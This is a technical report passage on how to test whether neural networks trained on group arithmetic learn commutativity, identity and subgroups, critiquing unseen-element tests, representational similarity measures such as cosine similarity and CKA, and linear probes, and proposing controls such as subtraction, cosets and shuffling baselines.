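Many language models use tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same vector to represent a token as an input and to score it as an output. Kvinge and colleagues don't mention tying. It would matter because 98 of the remaining problems in $C_{100}$ have 37 as their *answer*. With tied embeddings, training on any of those problems would also train the input vector for 37.

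The symmetry argument then no longer applies, because swapping two symbols as inputs also swaps them as answers, which changes the training set. A network that handled $g * e$ by passing the vector for $g$ through to the output could answer 37 + 0 correctly on its first attempt. If it also used the same geometry for inputs and answers, it might even answer 37 + 85 correctly.

Tying makes success possible, but it isn't always enough. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that suitable transformers can learn to classify relations among unseen symbols, such as whether two are the same, if the training data are large and varied enough, while MLPs can't with any amount of data. Producing an unseen symbol is harder. Transformers with large embeddings failed even to copy one until the researchers added a trainable number to each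 attention head, which let the input vectors pass through more directly.

This repair breaks down when there are several unseen symbols, according to Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*. If two symbols never appear as correct outputs, training pushes their output vectors together. For gradient descent with weight decay, the distance between the vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$ after one step satisfies

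$$\|W_j^{\text{new}} - W_i^{\text{new}}\| \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\|W_j - W_i\|$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, $r$ the maximum length of the final internal state, and $p$ the highest probability that the network gives to either symbol on any training example. As the network learns that neither symbol is ever correct, $p$ falls. Once $r^2p$ is below $\lambda$, every step shrinks the distance, and the network eventually can't tell the two symbols apart.

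The held-out elements in $C_{100}$ would avoid this collapse because they still appear as answers. If a tester also removed the problems that have them as answers, to make them completely new, they would collapse too. Lazić and colleagues got transformers to reason with unseen symbols in logic puzzles by combining a copying mechanism, a wide variety of symbols in training, and embeddings that they either froze or periodically reset.

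### Familiar elements in new arrangements

Another solution is to test the network on new problems made of familiar elements. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* does this with six-term sums, using a small language model whose weights were reset to random values before training. The commutativity test rearranges the terms of a sum from the training data, and the identity test inserts a zero somewhere in a five-term sum from the training data.

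A model that has learned to add could pass both tests by calculation. To rule this out, the experimenters included an operation $\oplus$ that assigns a random answer to each collection of terms. The answer stays the same when the terms are rearranged or a zero is inserted, but it can't be calculated from the terms. The model can answer a new arrangement correctly only by connecting it to the one it has already been given.

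The training data also included operations for which order matters, such as one that returns the leftmost term, so the model could not pass by ignoring order everywhere. It had to treat order as irrelevant after some operation symbols but not others.

The model eventually passed 99% on every task, and it learned the identity property from about 1,000 examples per task, far fewer than it needed for commutativity. Kvinge and colleagues found the reverse pattern, but this result shows that a transformer can learn what the identity does when it is tested fairly. The difference makes sense, because ignoring a zero is simpler than recognising six terms in any of up to 720 orders. However, the training data contained many worked examples of each property, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn either property as a by-product of learning a group.

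### Small new tasks as a test of what a model has learned

Retraining a network on a few answers and seeing which others change can also show what it connects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into an "inductive bias probe". They fine-tune a trained model on many small artificial tasks and look at how it extends each task to new inputs. Unlike the probes elsewhere in this report, theirs doesn't read internal states.

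In the simplest version, the experimenters give every state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few labelled inputs. They then test whether the model predicts the same label for inputs that lead to the same state and tends to predict different labels for inputs that lead to different states. Both measures are necessary for the same reason as in the earlier work on street maps.

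One model predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but did badly when it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational forces. The formulas that best described its force predictions differed between five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa, one of the researchers, compared this to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Both could predict orbits, but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks.

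Results for the board game Othello show why a baseline is needed. A transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer of the same design that started the small tasks with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello had therefore not made the model more likely to generalize from the small tasks according to the board. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained models tended instead to group boards with the same legal moves, which they had originally been trained to predict.

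In $C_{100}$, a tester could give each unordered pair of numbers a random label and fine-tune the network on one order of some pairs. If the network then gave 85 + 37 the label it had learned for 37 + 85, but did not give that label to 40 + 82 more often than chance, it would be generalizing the labels by unordered pair. If it gave the label to both, it would be generalizing by sum. Repeating the test on a network of the same design with random starting weights would show how much of this generalization came from the architecture. The test uses only familiar elements and would work even on a network that adds perfectly. However, it shows which relations between inputs the network readily *learns*, and those may not be the ones it uses when it adds.

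### Exactness at inference as a criterion

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues propose a much stricter standard in their September 2026 preprint, *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that a system generalises beyond its training data only if the representation it consults is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, meaning that the representation's parts and operations preserve the relations of that process on every admissible input, by construction rather than by being fitted to a sample.

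Rocha and colleagues add the rule that, in a system with several components, an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path that leads to it. This rule correctly predicts the failures in the unseen-element tests, because every answer to $g' * g$ depends on a vector for $g'$ that training should have fitted but did not. They also note that a network still gives confident answers when it receives a freshly initialised embedding. The group networks have no output that marks an element as unrecognised, so the tester always gets an answer to count.

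Exactness is less convincing as a general criterion. Rocha and colleagues describe a system, GraIL, that generalises to unseen entities without being exact, and they call its generalisation "empirical and graded". If such cases count as generalisation, exactness isn't necessary for it, and if only exact performance counts, the criterion is nearly true by definition. They say that a continuous system without a threshold could refute their view by giving exactly the right answers under an adversarially chosen shift in the data. But they treat a network that extrapolates $|x|$ almost perfectly as support for their view, on the grounds that its structure matches the function, and they could seemingly say the same of any other success.

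The criterion also can't show whether a network represents commutativity. A complete table of sums and the sorting counter are both exact on all of $C_{100}$, but only the sorting counter handles both orders with one process.

### What a fair test requires

The network needs some way to identify the new element. The language models that had to add with renamed digits at least received a list of sums that defined the symbols. In a group, a single product is enough in principle. Anyone who knows the rest of $C_{100}$ and learns that *blick* + 85 = 22 can work out that *blick* is 37. The table shows when the symmetry argument limits a network's accuracy on problems with one of $t$ new elements in *second* place.

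| What training includes | MLP | Transformer, separate output vectors | Transformer, tied embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New elements only as answers | At most $1/t$ | At most $1/t$ | No limit from symmetry |
| New elements also in first place | At most $1/t$ | No limit from symmetry | No limit from symmetry |
| Also one product with each new element in second place | No limit from symmetry | No limit from symmetry | No limit from symmetry |

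An MLP can't transfer what it has learned to an input unit that has never been active, even if it has seen the same element in first place hundreds of times. So a fair test for MLPs has to include at least a few problems with the new element in each place. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training networks on symbols that change meaning in every sequence.

Identifying the new element makes the test possible to pass, but a network could still pass by calculating the answer without using commutativity. To test commutativity itself, the tester could use an operation that assigns a random answer to each unordered pair, train a transformer on pairs with the new element in first place, and test it on the same pairs reversed. The network couldn't calculate these answers, so it would have to link the two orders to do better than chance. A second operation, with unrelated answers for the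 two orders, would show whether the network links them only when the operation is commutative.

To test the identity without requiring the network to copy a symbol, the tester can use longer expressions. Instead of asking for 37 + 0, the tester can check whether the network gives the same answer for 37 + 0 + 85 as for 37 + 85, again using random answers so that the network can't calculate them. This would require networks that accept more than two elements.

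## Similarity between internal states

A network that adds perfectly answers 122 to 37 + 85, 85 + 37 and 40 + 82. Its outputs therefore can't show whether it links the first sum more closely to the second than to the third, but its internal states for the three sums may still differ. Kvinge and colleagues reasoned that commutativity allows us to treat $a * b$ and $b * a$ as equal, so a network that captures commutativity might give the two problems similar internal states. The worked figures below are direct calculations unless a source is named.

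### Cosine similarity at one layer

The team used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$ but not on their lengths:

$$\text{Sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Let $v^k_{a,b}$ be the internal state at layer $k$ for the problem $a * b$. Symmetric representational similarity is the average over $S$, the same set of reversed pairs as for symmetric consistency:

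$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{((a,b),(b,a)) \in S} \text{Sim}\left(v^k_{a,b},\, v^k_{b,a}\right)$$

As a control, the paper takes the same average over different problems with the same answer, such as 37 + 85 and 40 + 82. It plots both averages at different blocks of a transformer trained on $C_{100}$, using five random starting points. The states for the two orders of a sum were more alike than the states for different sums with the same answer.

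The gap between the two averages matters more than how high they are. In a transformer, every state at the last position contains the embedding of the equals sign, which is the same for all problems. If the part that all states share is three times as long as the part that varies, two otherwise unrelated states have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The formula doesn't subtract the average state, so a high score could come from this shared part alone.

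The test comes from an earlier study of language models, *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, 2025). The study gave models problems such as $a + b$ and $a \times b$ and examined whether their internal states, rather than their answers, matched the way mathematicians think about numbers and operations. The models stored a lot of information, such as the divisibility of $a$ and $b$, and sometimes their states reproduced a patch of the plane. But these structures tended to be local and fragile, which is a serious limitation for a property like commutativity that holds for every pair of numbers.

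### Similarity before any training

As with the consistency test on outputs, the control matches the answers but not the elements. A very simple transformer layer shows how much this matters. Suppose that an untrained layer passes on the average of the vectors at the three positions. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the embeddings of the two numbers, $x_=$ the embedding of the equals sign, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ the position vectors. The state at the last position is then

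$$h(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(x_a + p_1 + x_b + p_2 + x_= + p_3\right)$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ only rearranges the terms, so $h(a,b) = h(b,a)$ and the similarity is exactly 1. If the six vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors in 1,000 dimensions nearly are, then 37 + 85 and 40 + 82 share four of the six, which gives a similarity of 0.67. Although the layer has learned nothing and can't add, it shows the gap that Kvinge and colleagues looked for.

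The test correctly shows that this layer handles both orders together. Its states fit the earlier description of a shared mechanism, because they encode the two numbers without their order. But the shared mechanism comes entirely from the design, so the similarity is no evidence of learning.

A real untrained transformer only approximates this layer. Its random weights make attention somewhat uneven, and its later blocks process each position separately before combining the positions again. The initial gap therefore depends on the network's design and starting weights. A tester should measure the gap in the same network before training and report how much training changes it.

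An MLP's first layer has separate random weights for the first and second numbers, so before training, its states for 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 are no more alike than its states for any two sums without a number in common. After the step that replaces negative values with zero, both similarities are about a third, because vectors with no negative entries can't point in very different directions. Any gap between them in a trained MLP would therefore have to come from training. Kvinge and colleagues illustrate their result only with a transformer, where the gap is harder to interpret.

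### Separating shared elements from shared answers

Two problems can have the same elements, the same answer, both, or neither. The table shows the expected similarity in each case if the internal states encode only particular properties. These values hold if the tester has subtracted the average state and unrelated parts of the states are at right angles.

| Problems compared | Elements only | Answer only | Elements and answer equally | Each pair separately, merging the orders only if they commute |
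|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same elements, same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same elements, different answers | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Different elements, same answer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Different elements, different answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kvinge and colleagues compared the first row with the third. A gap between these rows shows that the states don't encode only the answer. But the gap can't distinguish a network that always ignores order, like the untrained layer, from one that ignores order only when the operation allows it. These networks differ in the second row, which requires two elements whose product depends on their order.

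The team tested commutativity only on cyclic groups, where all elements commute, but it could use its other groups to compare pairs that commute with pairs that don't. Of the pairs of different elements, 360 commute and 6,780 don't in $S_5$, while 510 commute and 1,260 don't in $D_{30}$.

However, commuting pairs in these groups are unusual in other ways. Most of those in $D_{30}$ consist of two turns, so a difference between commuting and non-commuting pairs might only show that the network distinguishes turns from flips. In $S_5$, 119 of the 360 commuting pairs include the identity. A tester would need to check the remaining pairs separately.

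Subtraction modulo 100 gives a cleaner comparison. It isn't associative, so it isn't a group operation, but a network can learn it from the same 100 symbols. $a - b$ and $b - a$ differ for all but 50 of the 4,950 pairs of different numbers, the exceptions being numbers that are 50 apart. The tester could train the same transformer on subtraction and compare its early blocks with those of the addition network. If the states for reversed problems were equally similar in both networks, the transformer's design would probably explain the similarity. The last blocks are less useful, since a network that gives different answers to $a - b$ and $b - a$ must eventually have different states for them.

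The existing $C_{100}$ networks allow a rougher check, using pairs of sums that share one number, such as 37 + 85 and 12 + 37. Suppose that sharing one number raises the similarity by $s$ and sharing only the answer raises it by $r$, compared with sums that share neither. If these effects add up, reversing a sum should raise the similarity by $2s + r$. In the table's first column, $s$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0, so the prediction is 1, which matches the observed value. In the last column, both are 0, so the prediction is 0, but the observed value is again 1. Such an excess would suggest that the network links the two orders of each pair in a way that its encoding of single numbers doesn't explain. The effects may not add up exactly in a real network, so a small excess would be weak evidence.

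Tests of language models need similar controls. The prompts 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 contain the same digits, so their internal states could be similar regardless of what the model has learned about addition. Subtraction prompts can serve as a control, because 85 − 37 and 37 − 85 also contain the same digits but have different answers.

### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Other methods compare two systems by the whole pattern of similarities among their states. In neuroscience, researchers often want to compare a brain with a computational model but cannot tell which unit of the model corresponds to which brain cell. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed a way to compare them without matching the units.

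The tester gives both systems the same inputs and, for each system, makes a table of the distances between its states for every pair of inputs. The tester then calculates the correlation between the two tables, which is high if inputs whose states are far apart in one system also tend to have states that are far apart in the other. One of the tables can also come from a hypothesis, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. For a group network, one hypothesis might be that sums with the same answer have similar states, and another might be that sums with the same two numbers do.

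Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works on the same principle. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per input, containing the two systems' internal states after the tester has subtracted the average state from each row. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and applying the same rotation or scaling to all of one system's states doesn't change it.

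CKA can't replace the cosine test for commutativity because it ignores rotations. Suppose a tester applies CKA to an MLP's one-hot inputs, with the inputs for $a * b$ in $X$ and those for $b * a$ in $Y$. Swapping the two halves of every input turns $X$ into $Y$, and this swap is a kind of rotation, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet the inputs fully preserve the order of the numbers, and the cosine similarity between the inputs for $a * b$ and $b * a$ is 0 whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. CKA shows that the two sets of inputs have the same overall arrangement, but a network that handled the two orders by separate, identical processes would also produce two sets of states with the same arrangement.

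### How different systems can have matching patterns

Two systems can arrange their inputs similarly while relying on different features. If the glossy objects in a set of pictures also have similar shapes, a system that detects gloss and one that detects shape will have similar tables of distances between the pictures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using networks whose features they controlled.

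One network was trained to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as animals and vehicles. A second network of the same design was trained on the same photographs, each with a single coloured pixel added in a position that indicated its category. The ten positions were chosen so that categories far apart in the first network's internal states had pixels far apart in the image.

The second network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly with it and near chance without it, whereas the first network ignored it. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the two networks' patterns matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. The match was much weaker when the experimenters removed the pixel, or when they trained the second network with pixel positions unrelated to the first network's distances. The close match therefore came from the choice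 of pixel positions, not from a shared way of recognising objects.

Dujmović and colleagues obtained a similar result with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. A network that relied entirely on an added patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images.

The choice of inputs could mislead a tester in $C_{100}$ too. If one network layer encodes only the first number and another encodes only the answer, CKA between them could be 1 on sums of the form $a + 0$, where the first number is always the answer. On all 10,000 sums it would be 0, because the first number and the answer are independent. Running every input removes confounds that come from a selective sample, but not the confound between reversing a sum and reusing its numbers, which is present throughout the table.

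The inputs can also make untrained networks look alike, because random layers preserve some of the similarities among the images they receive. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) corrects CKA for similarities among the inputs. After this correction, two random networks in the paper's example scored 0.43, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version scored 0.72. The correction would miss the confound in the commutativity test, because the one-hot inputs for 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 have no similarity to remove. To correct for it, a tester would have to specify that the two sums share both numbers regardless of position.

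The opposite error is possible as well, because two systems can do the same job and have different patterns. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four units that respond to points on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less strongly to nearby directions, and not at all to the opposite half of the circle. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and $\varphi$ is the angle by which the whole set is turned. For two points a quarter-circle apart, the similarity between the states is

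$$\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

The similarity between the states is 0 when the units line up with the points and 0.5 when the units are turned by 45 degrees. A linear decoder can recover the position perfectly in both cases, so the difference doesn't affect what the system can do. If a group network arranges the numbers around a circle, the similarity between its states for 0 and 25 could therefore depend on where its units are placed on the circle.

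### Chance similarity in large models

Matching patterns can also arise by chance, and they do so more often in larger models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that even when two sets of states are unrelated, the expected CKA score is above zero and grows with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each state and $n$ the number of inputs. For purely random states of equal width, it works out at roughly

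$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

Two sets of random states as wide as those of Kvinge's transformers (1,000 numbers) would have a CKA of about 0.09 on all 10,000 sums and about 0.5 on 1,000 sums. Random embeddings for just the 100 elements would have a CKA of about 0.91, which someone could easily mistake for strong agreement. The cosine test doesn't have this problem, because two random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles.

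Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, so the highest score will usually be well above the average even if the models have nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly change which of the second model's states goes with which input, recalculate the score and repeat this many times (200 in their controlled tests). If the original analysis reported the best match across layers, they also take the best match after each shuffle. The 95th percentile of the results becomes a threshold $\tau$, and the corrected score is

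$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score and 1 is the highest possible. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They then re-examined the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, described earlier, by comparing vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For a measure of shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This measure compares the ten inputs closest to a given input in each model, and its chance level doesn't depend on the models' width. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were close together, but not on the distances between them. A later study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*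 (2026), applies the same shuffling correction to all its measures.

Shuffling removes chance agreement but not agreement caused by a confound. In the untrained layer described earlier, reversed sums have a similarity of 1 and randomly paired sums are much less similar, so the result would easily pass a shuffling test. Gröger and colleagues also caution that grouped samples require restricted shuffles. Sums can be grouped by their answers, and shuffling only among sums with the same answer would be equivalent to the control that Kvinge's team used. Ruling out the effect of shared elements still requires an operation in which order matters.

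### What similarity is good evidence for

Defenders of these methods can reply that many of the objections concern conclusions the methods never supported. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "similar representations" only as shorthand for similar arrangements of states. Such arrangements do carry information. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that a single linear decoder measures the states along only one direction, while the full table of distances captures the information available in every direction, provided the noise is equally strong in all of them.

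Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret several popular similarity measures as the average agreement between linear decoders trained on two systems. To measure this agreement, a tester would assign a random target number to each input, train a linear decoder on each system's states to predict the targets, and compare the two decoders' predictions, averaging over many sets of random targets. Different similarity measures correspond to different restrictions on the decoders' weights.

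A high similarity score is good evidence that two systems offer much the same information to a linear decoder. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the score concerns usable information rather than the information the systems use. Grujičić (2024) therefore argues, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, that similarity analysis can't establish that a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain. As Landau and Keren argue, a similarity score also can't settle what the states represent.

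An average over all possible targets can also hide a difference in the one property being tested. Suppose two networks' states vary in 100 independent and equally strong ways, 99 of which the networks share. Their linear CKA would be 0.99 even if the one they didn't share was whether two elements commute. In practice, states vary more strongly in some ways than in others, and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that some features affect similarity scores far more than others.

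The critics' recommendation is compatible with this defence. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later summary of the pixel experiments, recommends deliberately changing the inputs so that suspected confounds no longer occur together. The comparison with subtraction does this for commutativity by keeping the elements the same while making their order matter.

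Even a well-controlled similarity score does not show whether a network has discarded the order of the two elements. If two states of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the difference between them is 14% as long as either state, which may be enough for later layers to use. If the similarity were exactly 1 and the states had the same length, an MLP would have to produce the same output for both orders, because its later layers receive nothing else. A transformer could still recover the order in a later block by attending to the first two positions again. A tester has to try to decode the order from the state to find out whether the state contains it.

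## Probes for subgroup membership

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an internal state by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The tester adjusts the weights and the threshold until the outputs match a set of labels, while the network stays fixed. Kvinge and colleagues' only evidence that the networks pick out subgroups comes from linear probes. The scores below for particular groups and kinds of internal state are direct calculations unless a source is named.

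### The test and its results

Kvinge's team ran a network on pairs of elements and recorded its internal state at one layer for each pair. They labelled a pair "yes" if both elements belonged to a chosen subgroup $H$ and "no" otherwise, and trained a probe to predict the labels. They repeated this at different layers and points in training. The subgroups were the even numbers and the multiples of 5 in $C_{100}$, the rotations in $D_{30}$ and $D_{50}$, and the alternating group in $S_5$.

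As a control, they trained probes on a random set of elements, $R$, that was the same size as $H$ but not a subgroup. A probe that merely memorised which elements were on the list should do as well on $R$ as on $H$.

The probes generally did much better on subgroups than on random sets, especially in the later layers. But the results varied considerably between runs, and for some accurate networks the probe did little better than guessing. The team also noticed that, among the transformers trained on $S_5$, the probes tended to detect the alternating group in networks that needed more than 100 passes through the training data to converge, but not in those that converged after 20 to 50.

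### What counts as guessing

If a subgroup contains half the elements of a group, a quarter of the pairs have both elements in the subgroup, so a probe that always predicts "no" is 75% accurate. For the multiples of 5 in $C_{100}$, the same probe is 96% accurate.

| Group | Subgroup | Pairs with both elements inside | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Balanced accuracy from the product alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
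| $C_{100}$ | Even numbers | 2,500 of 10,000 | 75% | 83% |
| $C_{100}$ | Multiples of 5 | 400 of 10,000 | 96% | 92% |
| $D_{30}$ | Turns | 900 of 3,600 | 75% | 83% |
| $D_{50}$ | Turns | 2,500 of 10,000 | 75% | 83% |
| $S_5$ | Even permutations | 3,600 of 14,400 | 75% | 83% |

Kvinge and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the two classes, for example by sampling equal numbers of "yes" and "no" pairs. Without balancing, a score of 80% is only slightly better than guessing. The comparison with random sets is still fair, because $R$ is the same size as $H$, so guessing would score the same on both.

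Balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's success rates on "yes" pairs and on "no" pairs, is 50% for a probe that always outputs "no". But it creates another difficulty, because the answer to a sum contains information about the label. Suppose a state encodes only the answer, and the probe outputs "yes" whenever the answer is even. It will be right about every sum of two even numbers. Among the other sums, it will be wrong only when both numbers are odd, which is a third of the time, so its balanced accuracy is 83%. For a random set of 50 numbers, a probe on the same state can reach only about 54%, because the members' sums are spread almost evenly over all the answers.

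If the team balanced the classes, a network that encoded only its answers would show a large advantage for subgroups over random sets. Without balancing, it couldn't show this advantage, because a probe using only the answer would score 75%, the same as one that always output "no".

A tester can avoid the problem by comparing only sums with the same answer. For example, 36 + 84 and 37 + 83 both give 20 modulo 100. Half of the sums that give 20 contain two even numbers and half contain two odd ones, so a probe that detects only the answer can't do better than 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control. Its probes classified internal states as successful or failed, but states from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The experimenters therefore shuffled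 the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in their main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. Garg works with the share of variance explained, but the same calculation can be applied to accuracy:

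$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For the even numbers in $C_{100}$, using the answer as the floor gives a balanced accuracy of 83%, and the ceiling is 100%. A probe with 90% balanced accuracy is only about 40% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less information. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom stayed at about 80%, so the lower score didn't show that the network's representation had deteriorated. Garg also re-examined four influential studies that probed language models for geography, Othello boards, truth and users' demographics. Some of their claims held up against a floor calculated from the input text, but the text itself largely explained others.

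### What a successful probe reads

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be +1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. Both numbers are even exactly when

$$s_1 + s_2 > 1$$

A linear probe can apply this rule if the state encodes the parities $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the two numbers. The parity of the answer, $s_1 s_2$, can't replace them because it is +1 both for two even numbers and for two odd ones.

A probe that does better than the answer alone would allow is therefore using information about the two *inputs*. This doesn't show that the network combined that information, let alone that it represents the fact that two even numbers have an even sum.

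An MLP's one-hot input already contains the information the probe needs. The probe can give a weight of 1 to the input units of every member of $H$, in both input positions, and set the threshold at 1.5. This works equally well for a random set, so both scores are 100% at the input. An advantage for the subgroup can appear only in later layers, if the network loses some detail about which numbers it received but keeps their parity. This fits the finding that the advantage was larger in later layers. The MLP results are therefore evidence about which information the network preserves, not about information it creates.

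In a transformer, a probe at the equals sign can succeed only after attention has brought in information from the two elements.

A high score also doesn't mean that the network uses what the probe finds, a distinction Baker and colleagues draw too. For example, an accurate group network has to give 20 for both 36 + 84 and 37 + 83, so any remaining difference in its last layer between a pair of even numbers and a pair of odd ones doesn't change the answer. Earlier layers might use the difference to work out the parity of the answer, but only changing the states during a run can show whether they do.

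### Cosets as a control

A random set of 50 numbers differs from the even numbers in two ways. It isn't closed under addition, and it has no regular relation to addition. The odd numbers make a stronger control because they differ in only the first way. They aren't a subgroup, since 1 + 3 is even, but they are a coset of the even numbers, so their relation to addition is just as regular.

This control would label a pair "yes" if both numbers are odd. If the state encodes parity, this label is as easy to read as "both even", because the probe only has to check whether $s_1 + s_2$ is below −1. If the probes do equally well on both labels, the network separates the cosets but doesn't treat the subgroup as special. Kvinge and colleagues don't report such a test, though it would need no new networks.

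The flips in $D_{30}$ and the odd permutations in $S_5$ would also work as controls. So would any of the four other cosets of the multiples of 5 in $C_{100}$, such as 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 96. Each control matches its subgroup in size, in the accuracy expected from guessing, and in how much information the answer gives.

Probes will most likely succeed equally well on the subgroup and its cosets, because a network must recognise odd inputs as well as even ones to track whether an answer is even. If the subgroup did score higher, that wouldn't show that the network represented it as closed. Closure doesn't vary from one pair to the next, so no probe trained on pairs can detect it.

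Another useful control is the set of numbers from 0 to 49, which is neither a subgroup nor a coset. If a network arranges its numbers in order around a circle, these numbers occupy one half of it, so they may be easier to identify with a probe than a random set. If subgroups are also easier to identify than random sets, the reason could therefore be that the network represents many kinds of regular sets in this accessible way, not subgroups in particular.

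Cosets may be readable only as a by-product of something else the network computes. The forum post *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested* describes an unreviewed first project that trained transformers on two groups with 104 elements each. Linear probes often identified the coset of the product with 100% accuracy. The author compared the probes with a reference built from the few irreducible representations that the network relied on most. Irreducible representations are basic patterns from which any function on the group can be assembled. On average over 105 matched pairs of runs, the probes did no better than this reference. These patterns already contained the coset information, so the probes gave no evidence of a separate mechanism for cosets.

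### Control tasks and selectivity

Kvinge and colleagues' random sets are an example of a control task, a method that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They worried that a probe might learn the task itself, for instance by memorising each word's usual label.

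To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

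Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words were easier to recognise in the first layer, so the probe could rely more on memorising. Early layers of a group network may have the same problem, because they are closer to the one-hot input.

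A probe on $C_{100}$ can easily memorise which elements are in a set. It has only 200 facts to learn, one for each of the 100 elements in each of the two positions, and a linear probe on a 1,000-dimensional state has 1,001 adjustable parameters. The random sets of elements are therefore a necessary control. If the experimenters had instead given each pair its own random label, no probe could have done better than guessing on new pairs, so beating that control would have proved little.

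*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may not resemble the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. This objection is weaker for groups. Whether 36 belongs to a subgroup doesn't depend on the number next to it, so a probe could memorise a subgroup in the same way as a random set.

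Hewitt and Liang assumed that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its own method scored 74% on random labels, which would make that method the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection clearly applies to group networks, because an MLP's input identifies both elements exactly and so determines membership in any random set. The score on random sets therefore depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how clearly the state identifies the elements. A higher score on the subgroup still shows that subgroup membership is easier to read from the state than membership in an arbitrary set.

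Even when a probe does better than it would with random labels, there may be other explanations for its accuracy. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict which prompts would lead a large language model to give a certain kind of unusual response. The probe's balanced accuracy peaked at 87%, and from layer 16 onwards it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But a similar probe on a small model that never gave such responses reached 72%. The prompts that led the large model to give these responses were more ambiguous than the rest, and the small model's internal states also reflected this ambiguity.

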